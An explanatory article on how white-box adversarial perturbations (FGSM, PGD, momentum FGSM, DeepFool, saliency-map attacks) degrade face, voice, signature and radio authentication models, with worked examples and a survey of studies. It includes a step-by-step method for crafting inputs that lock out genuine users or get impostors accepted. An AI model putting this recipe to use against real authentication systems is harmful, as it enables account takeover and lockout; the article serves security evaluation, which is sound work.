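# How White-Box Adversarial Perturbations of Growing Strength Degrade Neural Authentication Models

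## How a neural authentication model decides, and what a white-box attacker changes

Neural authentication uses a neural network to check who a person or device is from a measurement, such as a photograph of a face, a voice recording, a signature, a stretch of mouse movement or a radio signal. The network turns the measurement into numbers, and a fixed rule uses those numbers to accept or refuse the person or device. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make that decision wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the modern method to 2013, when two research groups independently found how to compute such changes from a network's gradients, which measure how each input value affects the output. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and so can compute those gradients exactly. A security evaluation then has to measure how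 the harm depends on the size of the change the attacker may make.

Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, attacked a face system built from public components. The system compares two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity score reaches about 0.227. In the attack test, photographs of the same person scored 0.607 on average, well above this threshold. Mahmoudifar then altered one photograph in each pair, changing no colour value by more than 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and a human observer would barely see the face change. The system had accepted all 200 genuine pairs before the change, but refused 99 of them afterwards. When perturbations of the same size were designed to raise the score instead, the system accepted 165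 of 200 impostor pairs, all of which it had refused before.

### Two designs

An identification network has one output for each enrolled user. Suppose a voice system has three enrolled users, Ana, Boris and Carla, and Ana speaks a sentence. The network produces raw scores of 4.0 for Ana, 2.5 for Boris and 1.0 for Carla. Softmax converts these into probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, and the system names the user with the highest probability. Ana's raw score is 1.5 above Boris's, and the decision changes once a perturbation overcomes this margin. Lowering Ana's score by 0.8 and raising Boris's by 0.8 makes the system name Boris, so if Ana had claimed her own identity, the system would deny her access.

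A network of this kind always names somebody. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, call this closed-set identification and point out that it assigns an identity even to impostors. Open-set identification can also match the speaker to no one.

A verification network has no output per user. It turns any input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the system compares two embeddings. In Mahmoudifar's system a detector first finds the face, aligns it and cuts out a square of 160 by 160 pixels. The network turns the square into 512 numbers. The system does the same with the reference photograph of the claimed user and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists *a* and *b*:

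s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts if s reaches the threshold. Enrolling a new user requires storing one more reference but no retraining, which is a large part of the design's appeal.

Some studies report a distance instead of a similarity. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a robustness benchmark for face recognition, uses the squared distance between embeddings of length one and accepts a pair when that distance falls below a threshold. The squared distance equals 2 minus twice the similarity, so Mahmoudifar's similarity threshold of 0.227 corresponds to a squared distance of about 1.55.

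### Counting the errors

Genuine and impostor scores overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts the system refuses, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts it accepts. Some studies call these Type I and Type II errors. On unaltered photographs, Mahmoudifar's system had an FRR and FAR of about 8% each. The error rate at the threshold where the two are equal is called the equal error rate (EER), so the system's EER was also about 8%.

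An operator doesn't have to use that threshold. With a stricter one that lets in only 1 impostor in 100, the same network refuses about 18 genuine attempts in 100, which a bank might accept but a phone maker might not.

Mahmoudifar chose the threshold on photographs of other people and kept it fixed during the attacks. An EER computed on attacked inputs uses a new threshold instead of the deployed system's, so it can hide how many users the real system would turn away. FRR and FAR at the original threshold measure the deployed system's errors directly. Mahmoudifar's 400 attacked pairs included only pairs that the clean system had judged correctly, so the attack caused all 99 refusals. In ordinary use, these would add to the 8% that happen without an attack.

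An FRR averaged over users can also hide refusals concentrated on a few people. Suppose the 100 genuine attempts come from ten users with ten attempts each. The FRR is 8% whether the 8 refusals are spread across users or all fall on one person. Per-user availability, the share of one genuine user's attempts that succeed, separates the two cases. It equals one minus that user's own FRR, so in the second case it is 20% for the refused user and 100% for the other nine. NIST classes evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a finished model, as integrity violations, and reserves "availability breakdown" for attacks that disrupt other people's access to a service. A perturbation that locks out a genuine user uses an evasion attack to produce the effect of an availability breakdown.

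### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and works from its outputs or from a substitute model. NIST calls anything in between gray-box, such as an attack by someone who knows the architecture but not the weights.

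An attacker targeting a verification system needs the reference photograph as well as the model's weights, because the attacker is trying to move one embedding relative to another. Another picture of the same person also works if it gives a similar embedding.

The attacker may want the system to refuse a genuine user, which Yang and colleagues call dodging, or to accept an impostor, which they call impersonation. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) uses the term obfuscation for dodging. Dodging often helps the person in the picture escape surveillance. In authentication, the user is more likely to be the victim of someone else who tampers with the data on its way to the model.

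Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than lockout, and Kamel and colleagues agree, reasoning that the attacker has to reach a specific point in the embedding space. Mahmoudifar found the opposite at every strength tested. The threshold may explain this result, because a similarity of 0.227 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so an impostor only has to get inside a very wide cone around the reference. The average impostor pair was at about 90 degrees, some 14 degrees outside the cone, while the average genuine pair was at about 53 degrees, 24 degrees inside it. Mahmoudifar offers the same explanation in terms of margins. If this is right, which attack is harder depends on the threshold as much as on the network, and a stricter threshold would narrow the cone, making impersonation harder and lockout easier. The usual view is more accurate for closed-set identification,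 where an attacker can lock Ana out by getting any other user's score above hers, but can pass as Carla only by raising Carla's score above all the rest.

### The formal problem

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

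Here x is the clean input, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss. The attack strength ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The altered input must also remain valid, so Mahmoudifar clips every colour value to the range from −1 to 1.

The usual loss for an identification network is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true user. Ana's clean recording has a loss of 0.24. When the scores reach 3.2 for Ana and 3.3 for Boris, the loss has risen to about 0.80 and the decision has flipped. For verification, Yang and colleagues use the distance between the embeddings of the altered image and the reference image. The attacker maximises this distance to have a genuine user refused, and minimises it, or equivalently maximises its negative, to have an impostor accepted.

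An attacker who wants to change the model's decision works with the loss because almost every tiny change of input leaves the decision the same. The decision's gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction to move in. The loss changes smoothly, so a white-box attacker can follow its gradient, either in one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or in many small ones with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mahmoudifar used for the figures above. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong decision, so measuring the attack's success requires running the altered inputs through the system and counting the wrong decisions.

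The double bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change with one number. Two norms dominate this literature:

- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value. An L∞ limit of 0.010 lets the attacker change every value in the image, each by up to 0.010.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It limits the total and leaves the attacker free to decide how to spread it.

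A perturbation limit ε can be interpreted only if its norm is given, because L∞ and L2 limits permit quite different changes. A colour image of 160 by 160 pixels has 76,800 values. Moving each by 0.010 gives an L∞ norm of 0.010 and an L2 norm of about 2.8. An attacker with an L2 limit of 2.8 could make that same faint change everywhere, or could move one value across the whole range from −1 to 1 without reaching the limit.

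### Who actually holds the weights?

Many researchers doubt that white-box attackers exist in practice. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, call white-box access "highly unrealistic". They consider a service that recognises users by their mouse movements. Malware on the user's computer can record these movements, but the model runs on a secured server, where the attacker cannot see its weights or decisions. Kilany and Mahfouz make a similar point about face verification, where designers usually keep model parameters private.

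Evidence from real attacks supports this objection. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers get by with simple tactics. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity service that several US state agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In a later case, a man used wigs. The objection is still raised in neighbouring fields, for example in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions.

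An attacker who has the weights must still get the altered input to the model. Mahmoudifar altered the face after the system had detected and aligned it, which assumes an attacker who can insert data in the middle of the pipeline. Kamel and colleagues find that perturbations of voice recordings that work when the attacker has full access to the model often fail once a loudspeaker plays them to a microphone. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues criticize more generally that academics often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems.

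The main argument for white-box tests is that they estimate the worst case. NIST acknowledges that the tests make very strong assumptions, and gives estimating the worst case as the main reason for making them. Any perturbation within ε that a less informed attacker could find is also available to the white-box attacker, so the worst white-box result bounds the others. This argument is sound, but it has two limits. A particular attack algorithm may miss the worst perturbation, in which case the measured damage is too low. The bound also covers only changes of size ε or less. A wig is not a small perturbation, so a model could do well in every white-box test and still accept the man with the wigs.

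The weights are also often less secret than Tan and colleagues suppose. Mahmoudifar's network is free to download, as are four of the fifteen open face models that Yang and colleagues tested, including FaceNet and ArcFace. NIST notes that organisations increasingly rely on pretrained models. This evidence doesn't show how many working authentication services run on a public network, so it is unclear how often an attacker could get a service's weights this way.

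The evidence for phones is better, though old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without protection. The team also reported using unsophisticated tools to extract models from 66% of the apps that did protect them. The extracted models included commercial ones for face recognition and for liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera. Phone software often stores models in a converted form that does not support gradients, but Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool that reverses the conversion. They urge developers to test such models with white-box methods.

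So the objection is strongest for a system like the mouse-movement service, which keeps a privately trained model on a guarded server. In that case, a white-box result shows what could happen if the model leaks or an insider is dishonest. But if an app ships its face model to every customer's phone, an attacker with ordinary skills may already have all the knowledge of the network that the white-box test assumes.

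## Computing the perturbation

An attacker who has the weights can turn an ordinary input into an adversarial one in six steps:

1. Choose the goal, either to have a genuine user refused or to have an impostor accepted.
2. Write a loss that rises as the system's output moves toward that goal.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Move the input a short way in a direction that raises the loss.
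5. Clip the result, so that the total change stays within ε and every value is one the system could receive.
6. Run the altered input through the system and look at the decision.

Some methods go through steps 3 to 5 once, and others repeat them hundreds of times. Finding the gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also gives the gradient with respect to the input. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) adds that the attacker has to reproduce the model's own preprocessing, such as resizing and normalisation, to get the right gradient. A tester who gets the preprocessing wrong runs a weak attack and may conclude that the system is safe.

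### Writing the loss

The negative-logarithm loss for identification is called cross-entropy, and the attacker can compute it for any enrolled user. The attacker raises the cross-entropy for Ana to lock her out, or lowers the cross-entropy for Carla to make Ana's recording pass as Carla's. The cross-entropy for Carla starts at −log 0.039, or 3.24.

These two losses push the scores in different ways. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is the list of probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the user whose loss is being computed. Raising Ana's loss therefore pushes the scores of Ana, Boris and Carla in the proportions −0.21, +0.18 and +0.04, so most of the increase goes to Boris, the second most probable user. Lowering Carla's loss pushes them in the proportions −0.79, −0.18 and +0.96.

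An attack's success depends heavily on its goal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attacked a network that tells ten radio transmitters apart by tiny hardware flaws that show in their signals. An attack meant to cause any misidentification cut accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. At the same perturbation power, an attack meant to imitate one chosen device got only 21.3% of packets attributed to that device, though the share rose to 98.9% with far more power.

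For verification, the natural loss is the cosine similarity s between the altered input and the claimed user's reference r:

- To have a genuine user refused, maximise L = −s(x + δ, r).
- To have an impostor accepted, maximise L = +s(x + δ, r).

The reference has to be a separate recording or photograph. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), software for hiding identities in face images, instead lowers the similarity between the altered photograph and the original. When the two are identical, their similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero, so a single gradient step from the clean photograph would not change it. The toolbox avoids this by starting from a randomly perturbed copy by default.

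Some attacks stop lowering the similarity score once it reaches a target. *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* (2026) describes an attack on face verification that minimises max(0, s − γ), where s is the similarity score and γ is the target. Once s falls below γ, the loss and its gradient are both zero. This suits an attacker who wants to limit changes to the image, in this case to preserve a watermark, but it cannot show how far the score would have fallen under the full perturbation budget.

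### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM by treating the loss as a linear function of the input. Under that assumption, changing one input value by a small amount changes the loss by that amount times the value's gradient. If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

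x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Under an L2 limit, the attacker instead moves the input along the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε, so input values with larger gradients change more.

For example, a verifier computes a linear score from three input values with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and accepts any score of 0.30 or more. A genuine user's input of (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.50 − 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.50, which leaves a margin of 0.20. To make the system refuse this user, the attacker sets L = −s. The gradient of L is (−0.5, 0.3, −0.2), with signs (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.25, the altered input is (0.75, 0.65, 0.35), which scores 0.375 − 0.195 + 0.070 = 0.25, so the system refuses it.

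Perturbing each value lowers the score by ε times the magnitude of its weight, so the total drop is ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. The model rejects this user whenever ε is above 0.20.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each value moves up or down by 0.25 with equal probability, the score shifts by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.15. Only one of the eight possible sign patterns, the one FGSM computes, brings the score below 0.30. Real inputs have thousands of values, so random signs almost never come close to matching the FGSM pattern. In Ma and colleagues' radio tests, noise had almost no effect at power levels where FGSM misled the network on 87.2% of packets.

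For a linear score, FGSM gives the most damaging change that an L∞ limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

The method is only an approximation for neural networks, because they aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces of a network's function between a clean input and its FGSM version. It found more pieces along this path than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption of near-linear behavior. FGSM still fools many networks, but the gradient at the clean input can be a poor predictor of how the loss changes over a full step of size ε.

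### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD deals with this by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the input back within ε of the clean one. For an L∞ limit, projection clips each value separately. If a value starts at 0.40 and ε is 0.25, it may range from 0.15 to 0.65, so if a step takes it to 0.70, projection clips it to 0.65. For an L2 limit, projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

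The clipping has to use ε, not α. Ma and colleagues' printed algorithm uses α here, so an attack copied from it would never move further than one step from the clean input.

The number of steps times the step size α must be at least ε for the attacker to use the whole allowance. *FDeID-Toolbox* defaults to ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps, which allows a total movement of five times ε. The surplus lets the perturbation change direction when the gradient changes. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept ε at 30 and α at 1, and varied the strength of the attack through the number of steps. With those settings, an attack of fewer than 30 steps cannot reach ε. The equal error rate without an attack was 1.25%.

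| Number of steps | EER under PGD | EER under momentum FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.90% | 27% (26.70%) |
| 50 | 70.60% | 69.35% |
| 200 | 80.60% | 81.20% |

Ten steps of size 1 can change a value by at most 10, a third of the stated limit, so the top row reports a weaker attack than the limit suggests. Fifty steps are enough to reach the limit, but the EER rose by at least another 10 points between 50 and 200 steps, so the search was not finished at 50. An EER above 50% means that impostors typically scored higher than genuine users.

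PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the clean input, because the loss surface has many local peaks and runs that start from the same place may all climb the same one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the runs ended on peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks.

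This would make one start almost as good as many, but the evidence comes from images of digits and small objects and does not rule out isolated higher peaks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained to resist attack. A careful tester therefore runs several starts and counts the attack as successful if any of them changes the decision.

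### Momentum

Momentum FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, define it in two lines:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and dividing by it stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel is 0.6 at the first step and −0.2 at the second. Without momentum, the pixel's value decreases at the second step, but with μ = 1 the total is 0.4 and the value keeps increasing. Dong and colleagues start from the clean input and set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so the total change cannot exceed ε and they need no projection. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive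 Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs projection because it starts from a random point and its step size can be chosen freely.

Momentum helps mainly when the attacker lacks the target's weights. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations using the weights of one image classifier, Inception v3, and also tested them on Inception v4. On Inception v3, repeated FGSM succeeded on 100% of images with or without momentum, compared with 72.3% for a single step. On Inception v4, adding momentum to repeated FGSM raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. Bai and colleagues also found little benefit from momentum in white-box tests, where PGD and momentum FGSM differed by little more than one point at each number of steps. PGD is the simpler choice for a white-box test.

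### Clipping and scoring again

Clipping pixels to their valid range can remove much of a perturbation. In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) ran a one-step L2 attack with ε = 1000 on signature images of 150 by 220 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 255. That ε corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 5.5 per pixel. In successful lockout attacks, about 4.0 remained, probably because the blank background had a value of zero and clipping removed every negative change there.

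Image files also store pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding to them can undo an attack that only just succeeded. Hafemann and colleagues worked with unrounded values. If the attacker has to submit a file, the tester should save the altered image, reload it and score that version.

The final scoring should also process the input as the real system would. According to *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), which re-examines perturbations designed to protect people's photographs from face recognition, a deployed system receives only the altered photograph, so it finds the facial landmarks on that one. Reusing the clean photograph's alignment would test a different process. The study also calibrates the threshold separately for each combination of alignment method and network. But Mahmoudifar's attacker inserts the altered face after alignment, so scoring the cropped image directly is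 correct in that case.

In authentication, the stored reference normally stays clean, but *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026), which attacks verification networks, alters both images in every comparison. The drop in score it reports for genuine pairs and the rise for impostor pairs therefore describe an attacker who can also tamper with the stored reference.

### Finding the smallest change that works

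FGSM and PGD start from a fixed ε and show whether the attack succeeds. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, works the other way round and estimates how large a change each input needs. Write f(x) for the score minus the threshold, so that the decision changes at f = 0. For a linear score the smallest change in the L2 norm is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights. In the three-value example f is 0.20 and ‖w‖² is 0.38, so r is (−0.263, +0.158, −0.105), with a length of 0.324. This moves the score exactly to the threshold.

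For a network, DeepFool uses the gradient in place of w, makes the move, and repeats with a new gradient until the decision changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2%, because the search often ends on the boundary.

In identification, DeepFool first finds the nearest rival, who may not be the user with the next-highest score. It estimates the distance to each rival by dividing Ana's lead over that rival by the length of the lead's gradient. Ana leads Boris by 1.5 and Carla by 3.0. If the gradient lengths were 1 for Boris and 3 for Carla, the estimated distances would be 1.5 and 1.0, so the attack would move the input toward Carla.

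Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations about five times smaller than FGSM's on small images and more than ten times smaller on large photographs. Part of that gap comes from how they compared the methods. They measured size in the L2 norm, which is not the norm FGSM uses. They also gave FGSM the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so images that needed only a small change still received a large one.

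DeepFool is also not guaranteed to find the true minimum, so its result is an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of 2019 improves on it by pulling the search back toward the clean input and adding random restarts. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to change the decision, and searches for the smallest penalty weight at which the attack still succeeds.

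These methods are useful for comparing how close different users or inputs are to a wrong decision. If the threat model fixes ε, PGD is the better choice because it uses the full ε instead of stopping just past the threshold, where rounding could reverse the result.

### Changing only a few values

Sometimes an attacker can alter only a few input values, though by a large amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed an attack for this case in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack computes the Jacobian, a table of how each network output responds to each input value, and uses it to rank the input values in a saliency map.

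Suppose the attacker wants the network to name Carla, and raising a certain input value would change Carla's output by *a* and everyone else's outputs by *b* in total. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a rule that rates this input value zero if *a* is negative or *b* is positive, and *a* times the absolute value of *b* otherwise. The attacker changes the highest-rated values, recomputes the ratings and repeats until the network names Carla. Papernot and colleagues made a network misread images of handwritten digits as any other digit they chose with 97.10% success, changing on average 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 in a 28 by 28 image.

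In the three-value example, the attacker would pick the first value, which has the largest weight. Lowering it by just over 0.40 is enough on its own. If valid values run from 0 to 1, changing only the second or only the third would not work, because the second would have to rise to about 1.07 and the third would have to fall below zero. The table gives the change each approach needs to bring the score to 0.296, just below the threshold.

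| Approach | Change to the input | Largest single change | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change to every value (FGSM) | −0.204, +0.204, −0.204 | 0.204 | 0.353 |
| Smallest L2 change (DeepFool) | −0.268, +0.161, −0.107 | 0.268 | 0.331 |
| One value only (saliency map) | −0.408, 0, 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

No approach is best on every measure, so the choice should depend on what the attacker can change. A faint change to every pixel is realistic if the attacker can edit the whole image file. A saliency map fits better if the system uses a short list of measurements and the attacker controls only some of them.

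### When the loss does not fit the system

In signature verification, an attack's success can depend heavily on the loss it uses. In *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked SigNet, a signature verifier that compares embeddings by distance. SigNet was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls signatures by the same writer together and pushes those by different writers apart. They first tried standard attacks using the same loss. Several of these got genuine signatures rejected in 100% of cases but forgeries accepted in 0%.

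They then wrote a loss around the deployed decision. With d for the distance between the embeddings and τ for the threshold, the attacker minimises

L = d / τ if d > τ, and 0 otherwise

Three further terms keep the image close to the original forgery, smooth out the noise and match the stroke texture of the genuine signature. The new attack got 99.71% of forgeries accepted on CEDAR, a standard signature collection, and 82.93% on a Bengali one. Without the terms for texture and smoothness, the rates were still 92.32% and 65.02%.

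The form of the contrastive loss may account for some of the difference. In its usual version, the loss for a same-writer pair is d², where d is the distance between the two embeddings, so it keeps growing as the attacker pushes them apart. For a different-writer pair, the loss is max(0, m − d)², where m is a fixed margin. If a forgery's distance is already above m, the loss and its gradient are both zero, and the attacker has no direction to move in. It is unclear how many forgeries were that far away. Guo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that noise on a signature's clean background disturbs the image's overall scale. But when they confined standard PGD to the pen strokes, it still got no forgeries accepted.

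The 0% may also be unreliable. On CEDAR with ε = 0.05, one step of FGSM caused every genuine signature to be rejected, while PGD with 50 steps of 0.01 caused only 0.07% to be rejected. PGD's steps add up to ten times ε, so it should rarely do worse than a single step, and something was probably wrong with the standard attacks. The comparison is also uneven, because FGSM and PGD had to stay within a fixed ε, whereas the new attack is only penalized for large changes. Its 99.71% therefore does not correspond to any stated attack strength.

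Hafemann and colleagues' results suggest that standard attack methods can produce false acceptances if the loss is based on the verifier's score. Their system feeds a network's features into a separate classifier for each user, and they computed gradients of that classifier's score. With a linear classifier, the one-step attack caused the system to reject 99.42% of genuine signatures but accept only 1.15% of random forgeries, which are other people's ordinary signatures submitted under the user's name. The iterative Carlini–Wagner attack raised the acceptance rate to 96.55%. This required a root-mean-square change of 6.07 per pixel, compared with 1.35 to make the system reject a genuine signature.

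## Expressing attack strength in comparable units

Two attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in strength. Mahmoudifar attacked a face system with an L∞ limit of 0.010 on values from −1 to 1. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used the same limit and scale to attack speaker verification. A photograph usually fills most of that scale, so a change of 0.010 is slight. A quiet recording may stay between −0.05 and 0.05, where 0.010 is a fifth of the loudest sample. To compare the two attacks, a reader has to relate ε to the magnitude of the input values.

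### Pixels

For pixels, the conversion to the 255 steps of an ordinary image file is:

grey levels = 255 × ε / (highest value − lowest value)

| Limit as printed | Pixel scale | Grey levels | Same limit on −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 (Mahmoudifar) | −1 to 1 | 1.3 | 0.010 |
| 0.010 (for comparison) | 0 to 1 | 2.6 | 0.020 |
| 8/255 (*FDeID-Toolbox*) | 0 to 1 | 8 | 0.063 |
| 0.25 (Goodfellow and colleagues' digits) | 0 to 1 | 64 | 0.50 |

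The common 8/255 budget is about six times Mahmoudifar's. Mahmoudifar warns against reading 0.010 as "one percent of the image", because the attacker may change every pixel.

Mistaking one scale for the other changes the budget by a factor of two, which can greatly change an attack's success rate. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, an attack computed on substitute networks hid 3.2% of photographs from recognition at 8/255 and 59.6% at 16/255. Normalisation can cause a larger error. If a network's preprocessing divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.04 applied after that step equals 0.01 on the original scale.

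Changing the norm has a much larger effect. *FDeID-Toolbox* offers L∞, L2 and L1 limits, with the same default ε of 8/255 for all three. On a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, switching from L∞ to L2 without changing ε would cut the largest possible L2 change from about 6.1 to 0.031. A budget can also be an average. The perturbations compared in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* have the same mean budget of 16/255, but those concentrated on the face peak at 32/255.

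A tester can check a perturbation's actual size by subtracting the clean image from the altered one, provided both went through the same processing. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* did this for photographs that needed resizing and measured the expected 16/255. When the two images were resized with different interpolation methods, the same check gave 53/255 because it included the difference between the methods.

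### Radio and sound

For signals, researchers often compare the power of the perturbation with the power of the input. Ma and colleagues used the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) in their radio tests:

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(Pᵥ / Pₓ)

Pᵥ is the power of the perturbation and Pₓ is the power of the clean signal. Power is the average of the squared values, so the amplitude ratio is the square root of the power ratio, or 10^(PSR/20).

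| PSR | Power relative to signal | Amplitude relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| −54 dB | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| −25 dB | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| −5 dB | 32% | 56% |

Each 20 dB increase multiplies a perturbation's amplitude by ten, and each 6 dB increase roughly doubles it. Ma and colleagues' attack needed a perturbation of −5 dB relative to the signal to make 98.9% of packets look like one chosen device. That perturbation has 56% of the signal's amplitude, so it is not small.

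Audio studies usually give the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the PSR with its sign reversed. An L∞ limit converts to a PSR only if the typical size of the signal is known. If every sample changes by the full ε, then

PSR = 20 · log₁₀(ε / RMS)

where RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the signal's power. Wang and colleagues' limit of 0.01 allows −20 dB for a recording with an RMS of 0.1, but −6 dB for one with an RMS of 0.02. A fixed ε therefore gives the attacker more relative power against quiet speakers, and could make those users look more vulnerable than they are.

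When papers use different scales, the attack with the larger printed ε can be the weaker one. Bai and colleagues' speaker tests used an ε of 30, which is too large for a scale from −1 to 1. If they measured it in 16-bit integer audio values, which run from −32,768 to 32,767, their ε is about 0.0009 on Wang and colleagues' scale, or about one-eleventh of 0.01.

Attacks with the same ε can also produce perturbations of different power. Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification*, applied an ε of 0.0002 to the power spectrum of speech, which gives the power at each frequency. Against one speaker network, FGSM left a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.6 dB and repeated FGSM left 33.5 dB, which correspond to perturbations of 4.2% and 2.1% of the speech amplitude. The equal error rate was about 42% in both cases, so the weaker perturbation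 did as much damage.

Limiting the change to a power spectrum also allows larger amplitude changes in quiet components than in loud ones. Adding 0.0002 to a component with no power raises its amplitude from 0 to 0.014, while a component with an amplitude of 1 rises only to 1.0001. Park and Kim's own method does not change weak components. Its one-step version had almost the same signal-to-noise ratio as repeated FGSM (34.0 dB) but scored 3.68 instead of 3.24 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality on which higher is better, so perturbations of similar power can differ in how audible they are.

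A PSR is also hard to interpret unless zero means "no signal". A plain mid-grey photograph has almost no power on a scale from −1 to 1, but substantial power on a scale from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues added their perturbation to a processed spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time. Their −30 dB is a ratio of values in that picture, and transmitting a perturbation 30 dB below the radio signal would not necessarily produce the same ratio there.

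### Measured features

Some authentication systems use measurements in different units. Suppose a mouse-movement system records speed, with a standard deviation of 200 pixels per second, and click length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. A raw ε of 0.5 would be negligible for speed and enormous for click length. If ε is measured in standard deviations instead, 0.5 means 100 pixels per second for speed and 0.015 seconds for click length.

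Ma, Meng and colleagues used this scaling in *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026) to test a system that checks which quantum processor ran a user's job. They ran four kinds of experiment on three processors and collected 1,468 features from each run. Their classifier compresses the features to 119 numbers and picks the processor with the nearest average fingerprint. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which a processor's own measurements vary a lot. Because the classifier is not a neural network, the results are not evidence about neural networks, but the scaling works for any list of measurements.

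With sⱼ for the standard deviation of feature j in the training data, and s for the list of all of them, the two limits are:

- L∞: |δⱼ| ≤ ε · sⱼ for every feature
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε · ‖s‖₂

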